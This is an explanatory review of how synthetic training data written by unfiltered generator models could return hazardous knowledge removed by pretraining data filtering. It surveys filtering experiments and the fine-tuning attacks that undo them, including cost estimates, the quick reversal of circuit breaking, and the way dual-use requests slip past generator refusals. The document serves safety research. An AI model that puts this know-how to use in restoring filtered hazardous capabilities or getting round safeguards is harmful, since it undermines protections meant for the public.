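# How synthetic data can return hazardous knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data

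## Where synthetic data enters training, and why it can undo a filter

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on a chosen subject from a language model's training text so that the model never learns the subject. Some developers apply it to hazardous material in biology, chemistry and computer security. More commonly, developers leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse certain requests, or screen what users type. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering instead. EleutherAI's accompanying post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that never learned something dangerous is unlikely to help with it, even after a user has removed all of its refusals.

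Filtering depends on the developer controlling what the model reads. That control was easier to assume when people wrote nearly all of the text, but other models now write a good deal of it. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. An unfiltered generator is one whose training text nobody filtered for the subject in question. It may have learned what the student's developer removed, and it may reproduce that material in the synthetic data.

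### The stages of training, and what a filter does at each

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and developers divide this training into stages. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute has published its data and methods in unusual detail. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code.

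The next stage is midtraining, which some developers call annealing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has seen, defines it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture with a falling learning rate, so each batch of text changes the model less and less. Midtraining is meant to improve particular skills such as maths and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens then prepared the models for long documents.

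Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 first on about 2.3 million prompts with worked answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check.

A filter removes documents before the model trains on them, so each training stage needs its own filtering pass. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of roughly 6,000 that are typical of papers close to hazardous biology. Their strictest pipeline dropped every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the pretraining set and 9.36% of the annealing set. A milder version sent the flagged annealing documents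 to a classifier, a small model that separates biology close to hazardous subjects from ordinary biology, and kept the documents it cleared. The best filtered model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions test proxy knowledge, which is close to a hazardous subject but safe to ask about.

O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction training because their tests needed only single answers. For an ordinary assistant, the filter would also have to cover post-training data, which includes prompts, answers and reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before answering). Developers do filter this data, but usually for reasons other than removing hazardous knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues discarded traces that were incomplete, wrong, very repetitive or unclearly licensed, as well as any that mentioned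 other model developers. Their listed criteria do not include hazardous subjects.

### One fact, removed and returned

Gallium is a metal that melts at just under 30 °C, so it turns liquid in a warm hand. Suppose a developer wants a student model not to know gallium's melting point, and removes every web page that states it. The student pretrains on the remaining pages. It learns what metals and melting are, and may even see the word "gallium" in a list of elements, but it cannot learn the melting point from those pages.

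The developer now wants better data for midtraining and asks another company's model to write a school textbook on the elements. That model was pretrained on the full web. It writes without a source document, so the facts in the textbook come from its weights, and the chapter on metals includes a paragraph about gallium melting in the palm. The filter didn't catch this paragraph because it ran on the web crawl, before the chapter existed. The student trains on the chapter, perhaps more than once, and perhaps also on a quiz that the generator wrote to go with it. The student then answers questions about gallium correctly, even though the developer's record of the web filter is still accurate.

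In this example, the developer used generation from memory, where the prompt contains only an instruction and the generator supplies the facts. If the developer had instead provided a page from the filtered crawl and asked for a clearer version (source-based rewriting), the page would not have contained the melting point, which could have returned only if the generator added it. The developer could also have run the filter again on the finished textbook, though only testing would show whether a filter built for web pages works well enough on generated prose to catch the paragraph.

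### How much training text models now write

In Olmo 3, synthetic text first appears at midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues list no synthetic source in the pretraining mix, but the sources they label synthetic make up about 57.5% of the tokens in the midtraining mix. That figure slightly overstates the synthetic share, because 5 of those percentage points are Flan, an older collection of academic tasks recast as instructions. Maths accounts for about 19 points, question-and-answer sets for 14, code for 10, reasoning traces for 8 and instruction data (including Flan) for 6.

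Ettinger and colleagues held question-and-answer data back from pretraining partly because such collections, even with models generating more, were too small to matter among trillions of tokens. Other developers have produced trillions of synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, for a 20-trillion-token mix. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens of that mix. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from applying five rephrasing prompts to web pages of medium-high quality. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the top tier.

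According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), quality-filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion pretraining tokens for NVIDIA's largest model and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The synthetic web text therefore came to at most roughly 9 trillion tokens, though the mix also contained synthetic data in other categories, such as instruction-style examples.

Most of these trillions of tokens are rewrites of source documents, where the facts should come mainly from the source, so the totals overstate the exposure to generators' own knowledge. Much less of the text relies on what the generator already knows, and in Olmo 3 at least, that text is used in the later stages of training.

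Several developers name their generators, and the same few names keep turning up.

| Student | Stage | What the generator wrote | Generator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Midtraining | Maths problems and solutions | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | *OLMo-Detect* |
| Olmo 3 | Midtraining | Rewritten maths pages | Qwen3 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | Midtraining | Quiz questions from Reddit threads; questions on Wikipedia passages | GPT-4o-mini; Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Ettinger and colleagues |
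| Olmo 3 | Midtraining | New reasoning traces for maths, code and puzzles | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think | Post-training | Reasoning traces and answers | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Pretraining | Rephrased and translated web pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Pretraining | Factual questions, legal summaries, moral reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B variants | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

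Alibaba's Qwen models and the related QwQ generated training text for every student model in the table. Qwen3's knowledge of a subject can therefore affect models from organisations that had no part in training Qwen3.

Developers also reuse synthetic text to train later models. In January 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) described OLMo 2's midtraining mix as web data plus domain-specific collections, "much of which is synthetic". Olmo 3's developers then reused the whole 10.7-billion-token maths portion of that mix, removing only overlaps with test questions. Maths problems generated by GPT-4o were therefore used to train a second generation of models.

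NVIDIA's public datasets have spread further. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which describes an experimental family of models, lists 14 training subsets, all from NVIDIA's releases. One of them, Math-Textbooks, supplied 10% of the tokens. The training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes a collection of NVIDIA's specialised pretraining data (5.9% of the mix) and a set of maths instruction data (4.1%), each repeated five times. The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) also uses NVIDIA's instruction-style data, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset takes on obligations under the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. These legal terms already follow text from the generator to the student model, and to support a claim that hazardous knowledge was filtered out, someone would need to trace that knowledge in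 the same way.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering does not work equally well on all kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results on biology with two studies of toxic and otherwise harmful text, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. In both studies, after the same safety training, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from Maini's group. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they failed to resist attacks that put a series of harmful examples in the prompt.

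O'Brien and colleagues base their explanation on the difference between knowledge and propensity. By knowledge they mean a precise fact that appears in a small subset of the training documents. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, and a model needs no precise information to show it. A model can compose an insult from ordinary words and grammar, and a handful of examples will show it what the user wants, but it cannot work out gallium's melting point that way. O'Brien and colleagues call this explanation speculation, and they tested only one kind of knowledge, but it fits the results for both knowledge and propensities.

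If this is right, knowledge that is easy to filter out is also easy to put back. A fact that depends on a few documents disappears when a developer removes them, and in principle a few synthetic documents are enough to restore it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to propensities, which filtering did not reliably change in the first place. Cybersecurity fits the distinction less neatly than biology. Some of it is precise fact, such as the details of a known flaw in a particular program, but much of it is general skill at reading and writing code, which a model learns from an enormous number of harmless documents. The biology results may not apply to that skill at all.

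### Three conditions for reintroduction

Synthetic data can bring back removed knowledge only if the generator knows the material, its outputs express it, and the student trains on enough of those outputs to learn it.

A developer can test the generator for hazardous knowledge by asking it the proxy questions before using it. Published information about the generator is less useful. When EleutherAI surveyed the field in 2025, some companies said they filtered for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, but none described the method, the amount removed or the measured effect on the model's knowledge. A generator may therefore still have hazardous knowledge even if its developer reports filtering.

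Whether the outputs express the knowledge depends mostly on the subject of the prompts. A generator trained on virology is unlikely to mention it in a geometry proof, and about half of Olmo 3's synthetic midtraining text is maths or code. That should be more reassuring about biology than about cyber. The science question sets are more likely to carry hazardous knowledge. To make the data that EngGPT2 reuses, NVIDIA had models expand seed maths and science questions over several rounds into harder multiple-choice questions with step-by-step solutions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes synthetic answers that the generator enriched with "task-relevant knowledge", reasoning or explanation where appropriate. An instruction like that makes the generator more likely to add material that isn't in its source.

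Of the three conditions, quantity is the hardest to pin down. NVIDIA added questions that Qwen3 had written from Wikipedia articles to the final 100 billion tokens of a Nemotron 3 Nano training run. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that NVIDIA had converted to multiple choice, rose from 40.24 to 50.16. Synthetic data added late in training can evidently improve factual recall by a useful margin, though some of the gain may come from practice with the question format. The result supports the condition about quantity, but it doesn't show how often a generator adds facts from memory, because the facts in this test came from Wikipedia.

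The timing of synthetic data probably helps the student model learn from it. Ettinger and colleagues removed leaked test questions mainly from the midtraining and long-document stages, citing earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Olmo 3's training data also has its highest share of synthetic text near the end. However, midtraining is designed to improve skills and does not necessarily add much factual knowledge. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, only from 62.3 to 66.9.

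The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* give a very rough idea of how much text it might take to return hazardous knowledge to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers that the filter was meant to remove. Proxy scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Since 300 million tokens is around half of one percent of Olmo 3's synthetic midtraining text, a mix of that size could hold as much relevant text as the attack used, and the share would be too small to notice. But the attack used only dense scientific papers, whereas a generator's scattered remarks would be thinner and would compete with everything else in the mix, so the comparison gives an order of magnitude at best.

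O'Brien and colleagues also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the biology papers with deliberate errors, hoping that training on false information would make the filtered models know even less. The training often raised the models' proxy scores instead, but probably not by restoring the filtered knowledge. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice questions. On the original WMDP-Bio, for example, a test-taker can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. A higher score after synthetic training is therefore weak evidence that a fact has returned, unless the test also rules out such guessing.

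## What filtering the original data achieves

Synthetic data can undo filtering only if the filtering worked. The best evidence that filtering works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared their knowledge. Other groups have since varied the subject, model size and filtering method. They broadly agree that filtering lowers scores on the filtered subject, but disagree about how far additional training restores them, and therefore about how far synthetic text might.

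### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that used little enough compute to run over 400 million documents. They started from 24,453 biology papers that the WMDP team had labelled as close to hazardous subjects. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, on about 15,000 of these papers to list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked each term for relevance to biological risk, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The remaining terms form the blocklist. Many are harmless on their own, including "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so a filter that relies on the blocklist alone discards a lot of ordinary biology.

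The classifier, a version of a small model called ModernBERT, kept some of that ordinary biology in the training data. It cleared a flagged document only if it estimated less than about a 1% probability that the text was close to a hazardous subject. Adding this step to the annealing stage nearly halved the share of documents removed, to 4.96%. Even running both steps on all the data took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

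Filtering left less text to train on, so the filtered models trained on some of their remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count. Otherwise, a lower score might have been due to less training.

### What the filtered models scored

Models can answer many WMDP-Bio questions from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues built two harder versions. For the "robust" multiple-choice version, they showed three other models the options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868. In the "cloze" version, the model never sees the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

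| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

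With the strict filter, the cloze score fell to chance, but the multiple-choice score fell less than halfway there. The remaining multiple-choice advantage may come from test-taking tricks that still worked after the clean-up. The researchers also tested whether the filtered models did badly because the filter had removed too many practice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, excluding any that the blocklist caught. Both models gained about two points, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

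General knowledge hardly suffered, and three of the four filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

The main weakness of this result is that the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge either. The researchers trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scores 72% on the same test and 46% on the cloze version. The filter therefore had to remove only 11 points of above-chance cloze performance. A model trained on thirty times as much text is also trained on thirty times as many of the documents that the filter missed, and this experiment doesn't show whether such a model would stay near chance.

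### Why Anthropic calls a three-point drop a 33% reduction

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), in which they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small classifier to score every pretraining document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a cutoff. They then pretrained models with and without the filter on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general ability.

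That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% relative reduction. They count only the accuracy above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. I think this comparison is fair in principle, since a model that only guesses should still score about 25%.

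But it makes a small change sound large when the unfiltered model scores barely above chance. Each score also has an error of ±0.4 points, and if those errors are independent, the 33% could be off by five or six points in either direction.

By the same formula, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze version. The two experiments used different questions and models, so these percentages don't show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues left open how well their filtered model would withstand fine-tuning.

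### Fine-tuning on the removed text

*Deep Ignorance* did test this, and its most important claim is about tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to give a model the knowledge it was meant to lack. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on the WMDP papers, the collection that had supplied the blocklist. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps, so the distinct text came to only about 150 million tokens.

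Published accounts conflict on whether the filter was still partly working when the attack ended or had failed. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resisted the attack, which used 305 million tokens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance.

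The original researchers' account of their curves supports partial recovery. In the post that accompanies the paper, O'Brien and colleagues define a filter as tamper-resistant if the WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline after the attack, and they report that their filter met this definition. Full recovery would therefore take more than the 305 million tokens at which the researchers stopped. However, the baseline is ambiguous because the researchers also attacked the unfiltered model, and the papers could have raised its score too. A filtered model could then stay below that rising score while coming close to the unfiltered model's original score, which might explain the other description.

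The comparison with methods applied after pretraining is clearer. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, it did about as well as filtering, and somewhat better on multiple choice. But fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when O'Brien and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The same Wikipedia training didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than having it suppressed, since training on unrelated text can uncover suppressed facts but can't supply missing ones.

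An attack like this takes very little computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about 10 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, or roughly $50. They present this as the cost of reversing the filter, although their run probably reversed only part of it. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text is harder to obtain than computing. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and genuinely hazardous material would be harder to assemble than a proxy. That argument assumes that relevant text is scarce and takes experts to collect, which is less certain now that language models can write so much of it.

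### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is imprecise. A long news article may contain one paragraph on the forbidden subject, and the filter has to either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. Models can also learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried removing individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

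The researchers used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. In one version of token filtering, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced each medical token. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions to be about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

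Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. They compared the models' loss on medical text, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token. The "compute slowdown" is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

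The 7,000-fold figure for the slowdown is uncertain. The trained models span about two orders of magnitude of compute, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend well below the smallest model. It is more certain that the gap widens as models grow, because filtered models improve at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones.

The results on relearning look less favourable to filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, until the models matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as much fine-tuning text as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. That is a much smaller advantage than document filtering had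 over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, even though they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

### Protein models, and the price of relearning

The same questions arise for protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

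Filtering again had a larger effect on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. Predictions about non-viral proteins improved almost equally in both cases. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, predictions worsened mainly for those families. The models evidently needed examples from a family to do well on it, so filtering works, but only as long as those examples stay out of every later stage of training.

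Putting the examples back was cheap. The most expensive case was the 3-billion-parameter model, which caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. The estimate is a range because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. It leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. Both the cost and the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for text. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a very different kind of data, so it's hard to say which trend would hold for a large language model.

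Part of the lost ability also came back without any of the removed data. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher. Presumably the filter removed some general skill at this type of prediction, which a model can also learn from other proteins. The Wikipedia training in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, but most of Wikipedia has little to do with virology, and that test mainly measured factual knowledge. Harmless synthetic text on a related subject might still restore some of a language model's lost ability.

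### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

If a model can relearn filtered knowledge with little training, a developer might try to make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next token more probable, while gradient ascent makes it less probable. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text, then took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

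The researchers then counted how many tokens of PubMed text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The RMU models in this comparison had also trained on filtered text.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
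| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest models, suppression made relearning take about 20 times as much training, with little damage to general ability. But the advantage narrowed under longer attacks. When the researchers kept fine-tuning well after the models had recovered the knowledge, the suppressed models scored about the same as the token-filtered ones on medical questions.

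Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all of these token counts are small in absolute terms. 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, and with suppression the amount needed rises to about twenty novels. How can one novel's length of text undo document filtering here, when 305 million tokens apparently failed to do so in *Deep Ignorance*?

The results probably differ mostly because the researchers measured different things. The unfiltered models in the DETER experiments trained on educational web pages and weren't specially prepared for PubMed. A little PubMed text would teach any model the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which improves its predictions of such papers even if it learns few medical facts. *Deep Ignorance* used cloze questions, which test knowledge of particular facts. The models also differed in size and subject, so this explanation is only a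 guess. If it's correct, a small amount of synthetic text could restore a student's fluency in a subject long before it restored the detailed knowledge.

### What "ignorance" means in these experiments

None of these experiments made a model unable to learn the removed subject. When researchers call a filtered model ignorant, they mean that it scores lower on proxy questions or text. In the studies that tested fine-tuning, they also mean that it needs more training to learn the subject than a model that was taught the subject and then made to unlearn it.

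A model with a lower proxy score does not always need more text to relearn what it lost. Among the 521-million-parameter models in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, the RMU model was slightly worse at medical questions than the suppressed model before fine-tuning, yet it needed only a tenth as much PubMed text to recover. A developer who reports only a low proxy score therefore hasn't shown how much synthetic text it would take to raise it. Estimates of that amount depend on the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone may find a more effective way of drawing out the unwanted knowledge than the ones they tried.

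### Why filtered models can still use hazardous text

Filtering affects what a model stores in its weights, but a model can also use its context, the text it receives with a request. A student model that never learned gallium's melting point can still provide it if someone pastes a page that contains it into the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of the WMDP papers. The models did well when they received the relevant abstract along with the question. To answer, a model has to understand the question, find the relevant passage and match it to one of the options. Models learn those skills from all kinds of text, and a good filter is designed to preserve them. Filtered models can also still roughly recognize the subject. Rathi and Radford found that theirs could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens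 nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for hazardous text could simply read it, so the model may add little. This seems right for looking up a single fact but less convincing for tasks that require connecting many documents. They also suggest that companies that keep their model weights private could benefit from filtering, because they could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive material.

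Generators, like assistants, can use text in their context. A generator that never learned a hazardous subject can presumably still copy or rephrase hazardous material from a source document and pass it on to a student model.

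## How textbooks, rewritten documents and instruction answers carry a generator's knowledge

The facts in a synthetic document come from the prompt, the generator's weights, or both. A developer can filter the prompt in advance but has no comparable way to filter the weights. Rewriting a source document relies mainly on the prompt, while generating from memory relies on the weights. Many rewriting prompts also ask the generator to add something, so rewriting often draws on the weights too.

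### What the prompt contains and what the generator adds

O'Brien and colleagues published some of their rewriting prompts. They wanted their classifier to recognise biology close to hazardous subjects even outside scientific papers, so they had a Llama model turn each paper into an article, a lecture and an exam. They used these rewrites to train the classifier, not the language models, but the prompts resemble those a developer might use to produce training data.

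The article prompt required the model to keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical findings, and to add clear explanations of complex concepts. The lecture prompt called for relevant examples and real-world connections. If the paper doesn't contain those explanations and examples, the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. The article prompt also prohibited a closing remark that the original had no specific numbers, with an offer to add some. Presumably the researchers had seen such remarks in earlier outputs, and a model that offers to add missing numbers might also add them without asking.

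In the gallium example, a generator rewriting a filtered page about metals as a lively lecture may well add that gallium melts in the hand, because that's the kind of example a lecturer would choose.

A removed fact can also return through the source document, even if the generator never knew it. A developer might download a set of rewritten pages that another company made from the unfiltered web, or the developer's own filter might have missed something. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on data cleaning which found that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged only documents with at least two of its terms, so a page with only one got through.

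Rewriting can make such a leftover mention more prominent. If the developer rewrites the page in five styles, the student model may be trained on the fact five more times. An exam version might turn the fact into a question, since O'Brien and colleagues asked in their exam prompt for technical knowledge "likely to be unique to the document".

When a generator writes from memory, there is no source document from which hazardous knowledge could leak. A textbook prompt might specify the topic, the reader's level and perhaps an outline, and the generator then selects the facts, probably favouring standard ones. An instruction prompt contains a question, which can be about something much more obscure.

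| Synthetic data | What the prompt contains | What the generator adds | How a removed fact can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten page | A document and a style | New wording, often explanations and examples | The document still contains it, or the generator adds it |
| Questions about a passage | A passage and a request for questions | Wrong answer options, sometimes worked solutions | The passage contains it, or a solution uses it as background |
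| Textbook chapter | A topic, a reader's level, perhaps an outline | All of the facts | It is a standard part of the topic |
| Instruction answer | A question | The facts in the answer | The question asks for it or needs it as background |

### Rewriting harmful text to make it safe

Some developers rewrite harmful documents instead of discarding them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave web pages a safety score from 0 to 5, then had LLaMA-3.1-8B rewrite potentially unsafe ones with 12 prompts, in formats from podcasts to classroom lectures. They instructed the model to include disclaimers, explain why the content was sensitive, and write sentences that would each be safe when read alone. They released the resulting synthetic text, more than 100 billion tokens, as SafeWeb.

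They also turned the most harmful pages, those scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their full set of measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Maini and colleagues wanted to change how the model behaves, so they rewrote pages to "preserve essential factual information" that deletion would have lost. This suits their purpose, but a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge needs to remove those facts. The method takes documents that a knowledge filter might have removed and puts their content back into the training data in a more readable form. Another developer might see a dataset called SafeWeb and wrongly assume that someone has removed hazardous knowledge from it.

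It is hard to say how many facts survive this kind of rewriting. In one published example, the source is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and the rewrite is a conversation between a child and a parent. The printed part of the conversation omits the year, the place and the number of victims. The generator also added a detail by describing people hanging from trees, although the source doesn't mention trees. One example can't show how often rewrites drop or add facts, but a developer can't assume that a rewrite contains the same facts as its source.

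### Why refusals are only a partial barrier

Most of the generators that developers name are chat models, which have usually had some training to refuse dangerous requests. This helps to some extent, because if a generator refuses to write weapon-making instructions, those instructions don't end up in the student's training data.

But refusals depend on the request looking harmful, and a developer who wants a biology textbook has no reason to send requests that do. Much of the hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. One sample question from WMDP-Bio is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently. A course on gene therapy would cover that, and a model that refused to discuss it would be of little use to biologists. Yet a student model that learns enough answers like this one will score higher on WMDP-Bio, where the filter was supposed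 to lower its score.

A model can comply even when a request openly mentions the danger. O'Brien and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from which to write their test questions. They asked about the science behind biological threats and told it not to write about biodefence, and it produced 1,000 questions. The same model also rewrote the hazard-related papers with deliberate errors and turned harmful chatbot answers into plausible but useless ones.

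In each of these tasks the researchers supplied the source text, so Claude might still have refused to provide the same information from memory. Newer models may also be stricter, since Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, which came out a few months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Proxy knowledge seems much broader than truly dangerous knowledge, so the facts that get past a refusal are probably the less dangerous ones. Refusals may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to keep explicit instructions out of the training data, but not for one who wants the kind of ignorance that *Deep Ignorance* measured. O'Brien and colleagues achieved tamper resistance by also removing the surrounding scientific literature, which refusals mostly leave available to anyone who asks an ordinary question.

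### The synthetic science questions in Deep Ignorance

The midtraining mix for the models in *Deep Ignorance* included three synthetic sets of questions and answers, called Camel, on biology, chemistry and physics. Each set had 20,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, and together they made up 0.06% of the mix. *Deep Ignorance* is an unusually well-documented study of filtering, but it doesn't name the model that wrote these sets or discuss what that model had trained on.

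The filter ran over the entire midtraining mix, including the Camel sets. The researchers print two answers that the milder filter removed. One suggests ways to modify the antibiotic amoxicillin to work against drug-resistant bacteria, and the other discusses the relationship between protein levels and the progression of prostate cancer. Both answer ordinary medical questions that a generator would have no reason to refuse. Most of the removed Camel documents that the researchers looked at contained biology related to the filter's targets.

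Those two answers could teach a student very different amounts. The antibiotics answer lists particular drugs to combine with amoxicillin. The prostate cancer answer lists generic steps, such as collecting data, cleaning it and calculating a correlation, without identifying which proteins matter. A long synthetic answer can contain very few facts, so the number of tokens on a subject is a poor guide to how much knowledge they could return.

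The filtered models still scored close to chance on the cloze test after training on whatever remained of the Camel sets. This is mildly reassuring, because their training included some model-written biology without a detectable return of the proxy knowledge. But the filter had already removed the most relevant answers, and the whole biology set was only about a thirtieth of the size of the fine-tuning attack, which itself seems to have been only partly successful.

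### Teaching false biology

The most puzzling result came when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models false biology. They reasoned that a model that had learned the wrong facts might be even harder to retrain than one that lacked the knowledge. Anthropic had already reported changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents in a proof of concept.

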